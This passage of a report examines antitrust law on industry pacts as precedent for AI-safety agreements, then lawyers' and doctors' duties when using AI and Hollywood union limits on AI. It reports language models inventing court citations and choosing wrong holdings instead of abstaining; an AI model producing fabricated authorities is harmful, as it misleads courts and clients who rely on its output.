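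The ruling left clients free to choose engineers on quality and ignore price. Congress had made that choice for the federal government in the Brooks Act, which required agencies to select engineers in much the way the society wanted. The society relied heavily on that law, but Stevens replied that one buyer's decision not to seek bids did not allow sellers to impose the same decision on every other buyer.

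Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have decided the case on a narrower ground. The ban applied even when a client gave several engineers complete information about a project, so it went much further than was needed to prevent careless bids. Blackmun saw no need to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a professional rule. He doubted that the majority had left enough "elbow room" for rules such as a medical association's standards of minimum competence, which may reduce the number of doctors but still matter to the profession.

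The injunction barred the society from adopting any official statement that competitive bidding is unethical. Chief Justice Burger dissented from that part on free speech grounds. The society could still ask the trial court to allow a guideline aimed specifically at deceptively low bids.

### The dentists who withheld X-rays

In the 1970s, dental insurers in Indiana tried to save money by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. To decide what was adequate, they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims. A clerk screened each claim and passed doubtful ones to a licensed dentist working for the insurer, who could recommend paying for a cheaper treatment or paying nothing.

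About 85% of Indiana's dentists belonged to the Indiana Dental Association, which collected pledges from its members not to send X-rays. The association became less enthusiastic as it began to fear antitrust liability, so in 1976 some dentists founded the Indiana Federation of Dentists to keep withholding X-rays. They called it a union, hoping for the protection that antitrust law gives to organised labour, but later dropped that argument. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists in the town of Anderson and about 67% of the dentists around Lafayette.

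The dentists' case is the closest precedent for a pact that protects professional judgment. The dentists argued that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis, and that an insurer relying on one might refuse necessary treatment. They said the decision should stay with the dentist who had examined the patient. Insurers could still review all the evidence at the dentist's office, but that cost far more than relying on X-rays.

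According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), newsletters circulated among Indiana's dentists contained acknowledgments that competition tended to make dentists comply with insurers' requests for X-rays. Patients want a dentist whose claims their insurer will pay, so a dentist who sent X-rays could expect to attract them. The pact removed this reason to defect where nearly every dentist joined, and insurers there could not get the X-rays they asked for.

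The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered the federation to stop. A court of appeals set that order aside and accepted the dentists' description of their rule as a moral and ethical policy. The Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the order.

The justices judged the policy under a shortened form of the rule of reason. Although it resembled a group boycott, they declined to apply the per se rule, noting that the Court had been slow to condemn the rules of professional associations automatically. The dentists had agreed to withhold a service that their customers wanted, and could name no benefit to competition in return. The FTC had shown that the pact worked in two towns, so it didn't need to measure the market. It also didn't need to prove that anyone had paid more for treatment. Even if the X-rays were useless to insurers,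 the federation was not entitled to decide that for them.

The Court rejected the argument about quality of care on legal grounds, considering it the same argument the engineers had made. The evidence did not support it either, because experts disagreed about how much X-rays can show and the federation had not pointed to a single patient harmed by an insurer's decision. The justices added that insurers compete for customers and so have some reason to pay for adequate care.

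In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that insurers' clerks could not refuse a claim on the basis of an X-ray, since only a licensed dentist could recommend that. Where two dentists disagreed, the Court saw little reason to assume that the patient's own dentist was right. This reasoning would be weaker against an insurer whose software in effect decided claims while a doctor signed the refusals. Doctors who jointly withheld records from such an insurer would have better evidence than the Indiana dentists had, but they would still face the Court's legal objection that sellers may not decide together what information their customers need.

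The federation also argued that Indiana law prohibited insurers' clerks from evaluating X-rays. The FTC found no such prohibition, and the Court held that even if the practice were illegal, that alone would not justify collusion among competitors to prevent it. Competitors can claim immunity for carrying out a state's policy only if the state actively supervises them.

### A state board that practising dentists controlled

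The question of supervision came up again in 2015, this time over dentists who sat on a state board. North Carolina's Board of Dental Examiners licenses the state's dentists, and by law six of its eight members must be practising dentists elected by other dentists.

From about 2003, beauticians and other people without a dental licence offered to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers, according to FindLaw's text of the Supreme Court's opinions. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in this period earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

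State law did not classify teeth whitening as dentistry, and the board never made a formal rule about it, which would have needed an independent commission's approval. Instead, it sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and manufacturers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls evict the whitening kiosks. The providers stopped offering whitening. When the FTC brought a case in 2010, the board argued that it was protecting public safety, but the FTC found plenty of evidence that the procedure was safe.

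The board argued in the Supreme Court that it was immune because it was a state agency. Since a 1943 case about California raisin growers, the Court had treated a state's own restrictions on competition as outside the Sherman Act. This doctrine is an antitrust exemption, a law or doctrine that shields certain agreements from antitrust claims.

The justices held, by six votes to three, that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state has clearly stated a policy to displace competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. Justice Kennedy wrote that ethical standards and commercial motives may blend so thoroughly that even the people involved can't tell them apart. He was therefore concerned with how a board is set up, and did not accuse its members of bad faith.

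The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) lists what supervision requires at a minimum:

- The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure behind it.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or change the decision.
- The state must actually decide, since a power that it never uses is not enough.
- The supervisor must not be active in the same market.

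A board that fails this test loses its immunity but has not necessarily broken the law. A court or the FTC then judges its conduct under the ordinary rules.

Justice Alito, in dissent, thought that the inquiry should have ended once the Court saw that North Carolina had created the board and given it public duties. He noted that the scheme in the 1943 case also served the businesses it regulated. He asked how many practitioners amount to control, and whether a member who stops practising while on the board still counts as active in the market. He also worried about expertise, because accountants would be less inclined than dentists to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. The majority answered that a state may keep its expert board if it reviews what the experts decide. Expertise in AI is similarly concentrated in AI companies, so a government that delegated safety rules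 to a board of their engineers would still need qualified people of its own to supervise the board.

### The carmakers that agreed not to clean too well

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the article, fined car manufacturers for agreeing to limit technical development. This was the first time it had found an infringement on that basis alone, as the law firm Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) points out.

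Many diesel cars reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more fluid can clean its exhaust more thoroughly but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

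The agreement was illegal whether or not the cars broke emissions rules. According to the law firm Ashurst, the companies had agreed not to compete by using the technology's full potential to exceed the legal minimum. The Commission said in a statement reprinted by EUbusiness that they had removed the uncertainty about one another's future conduct. A pact to keep human review is also meant to remove that uncertainty.

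The companies argued that emissions cleaning had no bearing on competition and that they had organised their meetings to avoid legal problems. *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a commentary by another law firm, Portolano Cavallo, reports the Commission's reply that carmakers advertise their environmental performance and that, in their internal documents, the companies treated refilling as something customers cared about. The Commission classified the agreement as an infringement "by object", meaning one so likely by its nature to harm competition that nobody has to prove its effects.

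The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, which saved it a fine of about €727 million by the Commission's figure. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had not punished this kind of conduct before, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), a reprint of the official announcement. All the companies admitted taking part and settled, so the Commission did not have to defend its reasoning against a challenge.

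On the same day the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), sets out the department's own views and is not a formal decision. It is nevertheless unusually helpful about where a lawful agreement ends:

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object |
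|---|---|
| Standardised the filler neck of the AdBlue tank | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, and cleaning does not suffer |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company can set stricter ones |
| Concentrated joint development on liquid systems | Each company can develop and sell other technologies |
| Discussed when to warn drivers to refill | Customers probably don't choose a car for its warnings |
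| Prepared a common position on future laws | Influencing legislation is allowed, if they don't use it to coordinate in the market |

The other three were a shared software platform for dosing, quality standards for the fluid and plans for a refill network, for which the companies could share only anonymous, aggregated data.

The reasons mostly concern whether a company remained free to do better than its rivals, so a minimum standard for human oversight looks safer than a limit on what a company may build. But one rule can be both. If AI companies agreed that no coding agent may work for more than an hour without a person checking it, they would be setting a minimum for oversight and a maximum for autonomy. Customers pay for agents that work longer without interruption, so a regulator would probably treat autonomy more like the size of the AdBlue tank than like the filler neck.

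### What the decisions leave open

The bakery case still protects ancillary restraints. Two AI companies that built a joint testing laboratory could probably agree to keep its test questions secret, because the tests would be useless once models had trained on the answers. If the companies also agreed to delay all their products, they would have to explain why the laboratory needed that. In the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is sold if they did not harm competition and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding liability. Its example concerned a manufacturer of hair products and its distributors, which is different from an agreement between rivals.

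A safety rule may also be lawful because it improves the product or helps buyers to choose. Stevens accepted that ethical norms can promote competition, and the injunction against the engineers left room for a rule against deceptive bids. Software firms could agree on what "human-reviewed" means and let an outside body check anyone who uses the label. Buyers could then tell real review from nominal review and choose whether to pay for it. An agreement never to sell unreviewed code would take that choice away, much as the engineers' ban did. But the label would not protect people harmed by a product that somebody else chose to buy.

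Agreements that a statute requires are safer still. If Congress ordered every developer to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a promise from its rivals. Congress can also exempt an agreement, and a state can authorise one if it supervises the result. The Indiana decision shows that companies can't appoint themselves to enforce a law or policy they agree with.

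### Whether preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit to competition

Read strictly, these decisions do not allow safety to be traded against competition. A company may argue that its agreement makes the market work better, but not that less competition would make the public safer. This rule spares judges from deciding how much danger justifies how much collusion, and it guards against self-serving claims such as those in the American cases. An official of the Indiana association who later helped found the federation had told dentists in 1974 that "the name of the game is money", and the North Carolina complaints were mostly about price.

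Defenders of a safety pact can argue that it protects competition. The U.S. Supreme Court has named reduced output as an example of the harm to competition that matters in antitrust cases. A catastrophe that destroyed a market would end its output, so a court could count an agreement that prevented one as a benefit to competition.

Suppose a pact reduces a market's output by 2%, and the chance of a disaster that would end the market is small but well above two percentage points. The pact then preserves output on average if it lowers that chance by roughly two points or more. That reduction would be hard to prove. The Indiana dentists lost on the evidence partly because they could not point to any injured patient, and companies trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster would have no past cases to show either.

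The engineers' case is also an obstacle to this reply. Stevens trusted competition to produce safety because buyers choose among offers, and people who never bought an AI system have no such choice. The difference is real but smaller than it appears, because unsafe buildings also kill people who didn't commission them. Stevens wrote that badly made products can harm "the public at large" and still refused to make an exception. To consider the argument about catastrophe, a court would have to treat the survival of the market as a question about competition, which the engineers did not raise. Otherwise it would probably tell the companies to take their case to Congress, as the Supreme Court told the engineers.

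## Lawyers and doctors: professional duties to keep the decision with a person

Only a licensed clinician may prescribe drugs, and in most American courts only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else. Licence holders are personally responsible for their work. Lawyers' and doctors' associations have applied the same arrangement to AI, which may draft or recommend but must leave the decision to a named person. Courts, licensing boards and statutes back much of what these professions require of their members, whereas the engineers' and dentists' associations that lost in the Supreme Court had tried to enforce a standard by private agreement.

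Licensing changes the payoffs in the repeated game between two firms. The duty belongs to the individual, who can rarely excuse a breach by citing an employer's policy. A regulator can revoke the licence, so a breach puts a whole career's income at risk, not just the profit from one case. A client harmed by careless work can sue for malpractice, which gives the insurer a reason to ask how the office uses AI. Lawyers' monopoly on legal practice also protects them from rivals that never sign an agreement, because a software company can't simply open a law practice and undercut the lawyers who check their work.

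### What American lawyers owe when they use AI

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association, writes model rules of conduct that the states adapt. In July 2024 its ethics committee applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. A lawyer must understand a tool well enough to know its limits, and must get the client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a tool that might reuse it. Senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI use for their firms. The amount of checking the output needs depends on the tool and the task, but a lawyer may not rely on AI alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim.

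Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes generating a draft with an AI tool may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. The client pays for the review, so the firm has little reason to skip it. On a fixed fee, the firm bears the cost of the review and is more tempted to skip it.

The ABA and the New York State Bar Association are voluntary bodies and can't discipline anybody. The New York association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October. The binding rules come from the state courts that license lawyers and from procedural rules such as Rule 11 in the federal courts, under which a lawyer's signature vouches for the legal arguments in a filing.

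### How courts punish an unread citation

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, or cite real ones for things they don't support. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. It held about 712 rulings at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,203 by October 2026, and that 1,264 of those rulings dated from that year. Charlotin must therefore have added over 200 older rulings after the end of 2025.

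A minority of the US entries involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) take similar growth as evidence that neither sanctions nor better models have solved the problem. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. If that number has grown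 faster than the database, the average lawyer may be checking more carefully than before.

The usual penalty is small. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and the median among the 158 entries with a dollar figure is $3,000. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each of the 60 cases in a long brief, the check takes ten hours, which at $300 an hour also comes to $3,000. A lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip the check unless almost certain to get caught.

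Some judges have gone much further. In a New York trademark case, a defence lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He then cited another fake case in his explanation to the court, and did so again in a proposed reply. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked it himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. She held that even by his own account he had broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read, though she did not object to his use of AI.

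An Illinois case shows how a check can lapse inside a large firm. A partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief and expected other partners to review it. They did, but the lead lawyer said he did not see checking the cases as part of his final review. The firm, which has about 440 lawyers, had once required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in briefs, but by then it required only that the lawyer review the output "meticulously". The firm was penalized $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

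Courts can catch these breaches because anyone can check a citation and the other side gains by exposing a fake. Few of the promises in the chemical or software industries were checked by someone with such a strong motive. But an opponent can check only what can be looked up, so a brief whose citations are all sound may still contain an argument that no lawyer has thought about.

Courts and legislatures have begun to spell out what a signature means. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026), Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules* and The Journal's *Using AI in court?* describe five of the new rules:

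| Where | In force from | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| US Court of Appeals, Tenth Circuit | January 2027 | Certify that a person verified that each authority exists, supports the point and is accurately quoted |
| California (SB 574) | January 2027 | Take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output, disclose AI use in filings, and not delegate the practice of law to AI |
| Texas | No final order by December 2026 | Vouch that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
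| Ontario | September 2026 | Sign a statement that each authority is genuine and supports the point |
| Irish High Court | September 2026 | Verify AI output independently, and not merely with another AI tool |

The Tenth Circuit first proposed a rule for documents prepared with generative AI, then extended it to every filing, so a judge there won't have to establish that a lawyer used AI. That can be hard to do; in an Ontario case, a lawyer whose document contained seven fake quotations denied using AI. California's statute is vaguer because it doesn't define "reasonable steps" or what counts as delegating the practice of law.

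Software could take over part of the checking. Demir gave AI models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 questions, none of the listed holdings was correct, and the models had the option to say so. Six general-purpose models still chose a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. When Demir accepted the most accurate model's answer only if a second, differently designed model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half. The best checking system that Liu and colleagues tested found 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but its overall score implies that more than half of its alarms were false. Such tools could help a lawyer decide where to look first. They aren't yet reliable enough for the lawyer to read only the flagged citations, and the Tenth Circuit's rule wouldn't allow it.

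### Garfield, and clients without a lawyer

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose only service is an AI litigation assistant. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Prices start at £2 for a "polite chaser" letter, according to the Law Society Gazette.

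The SRA did not exempt Garfield from professional duties. Named solicitors remain accountable for the service, according to Scottish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator*, and the firm must carry insurance like any other. The regulator also sought assurance that Garfield had a process for checking the quality of its work. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it is not allowed to suggest case law, which removes the main source of invented citations.

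None of these published safeguards requires a solicitor to read each letter before it goes out. The client approves each step, but usually knows only the debt and not the law. The solicitors answer for the result, so they carry the risk if the checks are poor. This seems reasonable for a £2 letter, since even five minutes of a solicitor's time would cost more than the client pays.

Garfield probably takes little work from lawyers who check everything by hand, because few of them would chase a small debt at that price. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, argued that many people and small businesses struggle to get any legal help, and that the profession must not "pull up the drawbridge". Pressure on other firms will grow if the same method works for larger disputes. Legal Futures reports that the company was already looking at small claims over housing repairs.

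Clients can also ask a chatbot instead of hiring a law firm. The lawyers' monopoly stops a company from acting as somebody's lawyer, but it doesn't stop people from drafting their own court papers, and people who do this make up most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. They have no licence to lose, and judges often let them off with a warning. So even if every lawyer kept the profession's promise, a growing share of legal documents could reach the courts without any expert check.

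### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met that requirement. A program called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor, who rejected it in a batch with others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

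That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the period, which at the average speed would have taken her about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that "we literally click and submit". The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. The oversight was nominal, even though the process used only a list of codes and a button, not advanced AI.

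The scheme would not have saved money if doctors had really reviewed each claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Paying those claims would have been cheaper than having a doctor open every file. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months.

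Patients had little chance of noticing because the refusal letter carried a doctor's signature, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The reporters learned the speeds from an internal spreadsheet. Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's development, said his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives said others existed across the industry. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it used one. An insurer that paid for real review would have been competing with companies that avoided the expense.

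Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment if their claims were rejected. Cigna declined to give further details.

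The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it had broken the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. It did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

### What the medical association and California asked for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist doctors and not replace them. In June 2023, soon after the Cigna report, the AMA called for closer regulation of insurers that use AI to decide on coverage. It wanted a doctor or other qualified clinician with no incentive to refuse care to examine the patient's records before any denial. The AMA has no authority over insurers, and doctors do not have to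 join it.

California turned much of this into law with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers may use AI to review claims, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. State regulators may inspect the software.

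A doctor who rejected 50 claims at once without opening a file would not meet that standard. But California already required a thorough and fair investigation when PxDx was running, and the state's former insurance commissioner told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly satisfy that requirement. Nobody outside Cigna, however, could see how long a review took. SB 1120 sets no minimum time either, so enforcing it depends on regulators asking for the logs. It also doesn't apply to the many employers that insure their own staff, because federal law governs their plans.

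### Whether doctors correct a wrong recommendation

A doctor who opens the file may still follow an AI's wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to judge its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

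Doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received the partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial was small, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Still, these doctors knew more than most about AI's mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

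An earlier experiment suggests that experience helps doctors catch an AI's errors, but only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. If the law requires a competent doctor to decide, the doctor will catch some of the AI's errors but may not catch most of them.

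### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let AI renew prescriptions. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it covers 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

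When Doctronic's prescription refill pilot began in Utah, the company said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 91% and 99% figures measure different things. The pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing each decision.

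Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would renew 72, and a doctor would object to six or seven of those renewals, which would go out if no doctor checked them. Some of the objections may have been cautious rather than necessary, so some of those renewals may not have been dangerous. On the other hand, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and if they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, the mammogram experiment suggests they agreed too readily. A fairer test would have doctors decide first. The sample was also small, and the state has started an independent review.

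Utah's medical licensing board was not part of the decision. In April, the board wrote to the state to object to the pilot and complained about how late it had learned of the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department replied the next day, and the pilot continued.

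One dispute was about what patient information the AI has. A pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026) that when a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, a pharmacist can take the patient's blood pressure but Doctronic's system can't. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing medical records. It weighs the benefits of the records against what clinicians nationwide normally have in front of them when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the AI makes patients worse off, because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without measuring anything.

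### Patients' safety or doctors' incomes

Lawyers and doctors have money at stake. Requiring a doctor to approve every renewal creates paid work for doctors. Stricter review of insurers' refusals also helps them, since a refused claim may leave them with an unpaid bill. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120. The Indiana dentists also cited patients' welfare while protecting their own business.

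Self-interest can't fully explain these duties, however. Opinion 512 forbids lawyers to charge for hours that AI saved them, which reduces their income. The duty to read a case before citing it protects clients, who can lose the lawsuit, and opponents, who would otherwise waste money looking for a ruling that doesn't exist. The check is worth the effort because a lawyer who looks up an invented case will nearly always discover that it isn't real.

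The argument for a doctor's signature on every routine renewal is weaker. The check catches fewer errors, and patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine while they wait. The Utah figures don't yet justify removing the doctor, because a 9% disagreement rate is too high to ignore until we know what the objections were. If the independent review finds that few of them mattered, the requirement will look more like a way to protect doctors' incomes than a way to keep patients safe.

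The norm does not depend mainly on ethics in either profession. The doctors at Cigna had licences and a professional duty, but their employer measured their speed and the patients couldn't see them work. Lawyers face opponents who look up their citations and judges who can punish them the same month. Utah's licensing board has the expertise to judge Doctronic's system, but the state has agreed not to enforce the conduct laws that would normally give the board's objections force.

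## Hollywood writers and actors: limits on AI set by collective bargaining

Hollywood's major studios and streaming services compete for the same audiences, but they negotiate with unions as a group through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The limits on AI in its contracts with the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, bind all the companies it represents, so a studio that accepts a limit knows that its main rivals have accepted it too. Unlike lawyers and doctors, writers and actors have no professional licence that keeps others out of their work, so they rely on the contract and the threat of a strike.

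### The 2023 contracts

In 2023, writers went on strike for 148 days and actors for 118, both partly over AI. The studios first answered the writers' AI proposal by offering annual meetings about technology, but the contract that ended the writers' strike went much further.

The WGA contract's best-known rule is that AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and other writing that earns a writer pay and credit. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights*, AI output never counts as literary material. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay to fix, it must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay only a rewrite fee. The rule still allows the studio to generate the draft with AI, but removes much of the saving.

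A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require the writer to, as HR Dive reports. The company must also tell writers when material it gives them came wholly or partly from AI, according to Fortune (2023). The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild kept the right to argue that such training is prohibited.

The actors' contract deals mainly with digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) requires a producer to get an actor's consent to create a replica with the actor's help, and further consent to use it in new material that departs from what the actor was hired to perform. The consent must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms. An actor can give this consent in the employment contract, when a little-known actor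 who refuses may lose the job. To use the replica in a different film, the producer must normally ask again later and bargain separately.

If a replica plays scenes that the actor would otherwise have played in person, the actor generally earns a day's pay for each day the work would have taken. If an actor is hired for one day and the replica does nine more days' work, the actor would earn ten days' pay. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith.

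The 2023 contract gave much weaker protection against synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but resemble no identifiable actor. A producer who wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any", but the union could not refuse permission.

### What changed in 2026

The writers' new contract runs until May 2030. It keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one, according to WGA (2026). A company that licenses writers' work to another company to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026) limits this requirement to paid licences to unaffiliated companies for systems open to the public, so a studio that trains its own model does not have to notify the guild.

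The guild had concerns besides AI. Its health plan had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026), and the new contract is expected to bring the plan $321 million. John August, who co-chaired the negotiating committee, told the Los Angeles Times (*Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios*, 2026) that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike while the industry was shrinking.

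The actors gained more on AI. Their contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the new terms. Producers can no longer avoid the replica rules by building a replica from existing footage without scanning the actor. From July 2027, they will need an actor's consent to dub the actor into another language with a replica, which the 2023 contract let them do freely. During a strike, they also may not use a replica if its use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work.

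The union was expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human actor would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*). The producers instead agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. The contract doesn't define that phrase, and a statement of intent is weaker than a promise, although the union can seek damages if a producer violates it.

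The directors' union's 2026 agreement comes closer to giving its members control over the work itself. It reinforces directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

Only some of these clauses protect human authority:

| Clause | What it gives people | What it protects |
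|---|---|---|
| No compulsory use of AI (writers, 2023) | A writer can refuse to work with it | Authority over one's own work |
| Consent to replicas (actors, 2023 and 2026) | An actor can refuse a use | Authority over one's own likeness |
| Creative authority over AI footage (directors, 2026) | A director can shape what AI produces | Authority over the work |
| Disclosure of AI material (writers, 2023) | A writer knows where a text came from | Information, with no power to stop its use |
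| AI text is not literary material (writers, 2023) | The first human writer gets full pay and credit | Pay and credit |
| Wages for a replica's work (actors, 2023) | The actor earns what the work would have paid | Pay |
| Limits on synthetic performers (actors, 2026) | The union can bargain and claim damages | Jobs and pay, with no veto |
| Notice of training licences (both unions, 2026) | The union can ask for a meeting | Information, and perhaps pay |

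The clauses for writers and actors give them no say over whether a studio makes a film or how it uses AI to choose scripts. Executives make those decisions and may leave as much of them to AI as they like.

### Grievances, arbitration and strikes

A union that suspects a breach files a grievance, a formal complaint to the company. If the union and the company can't settle it, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. For actors' claims under the 2023 AI clauses, an arbitrator can award only money. A studio that uses a replica without consent may have to pay for it, but the arbitrator can't order the scene removed. This weakens the actor's power to refuse, though actors may also have claims under state laws that protect a person's likeness.

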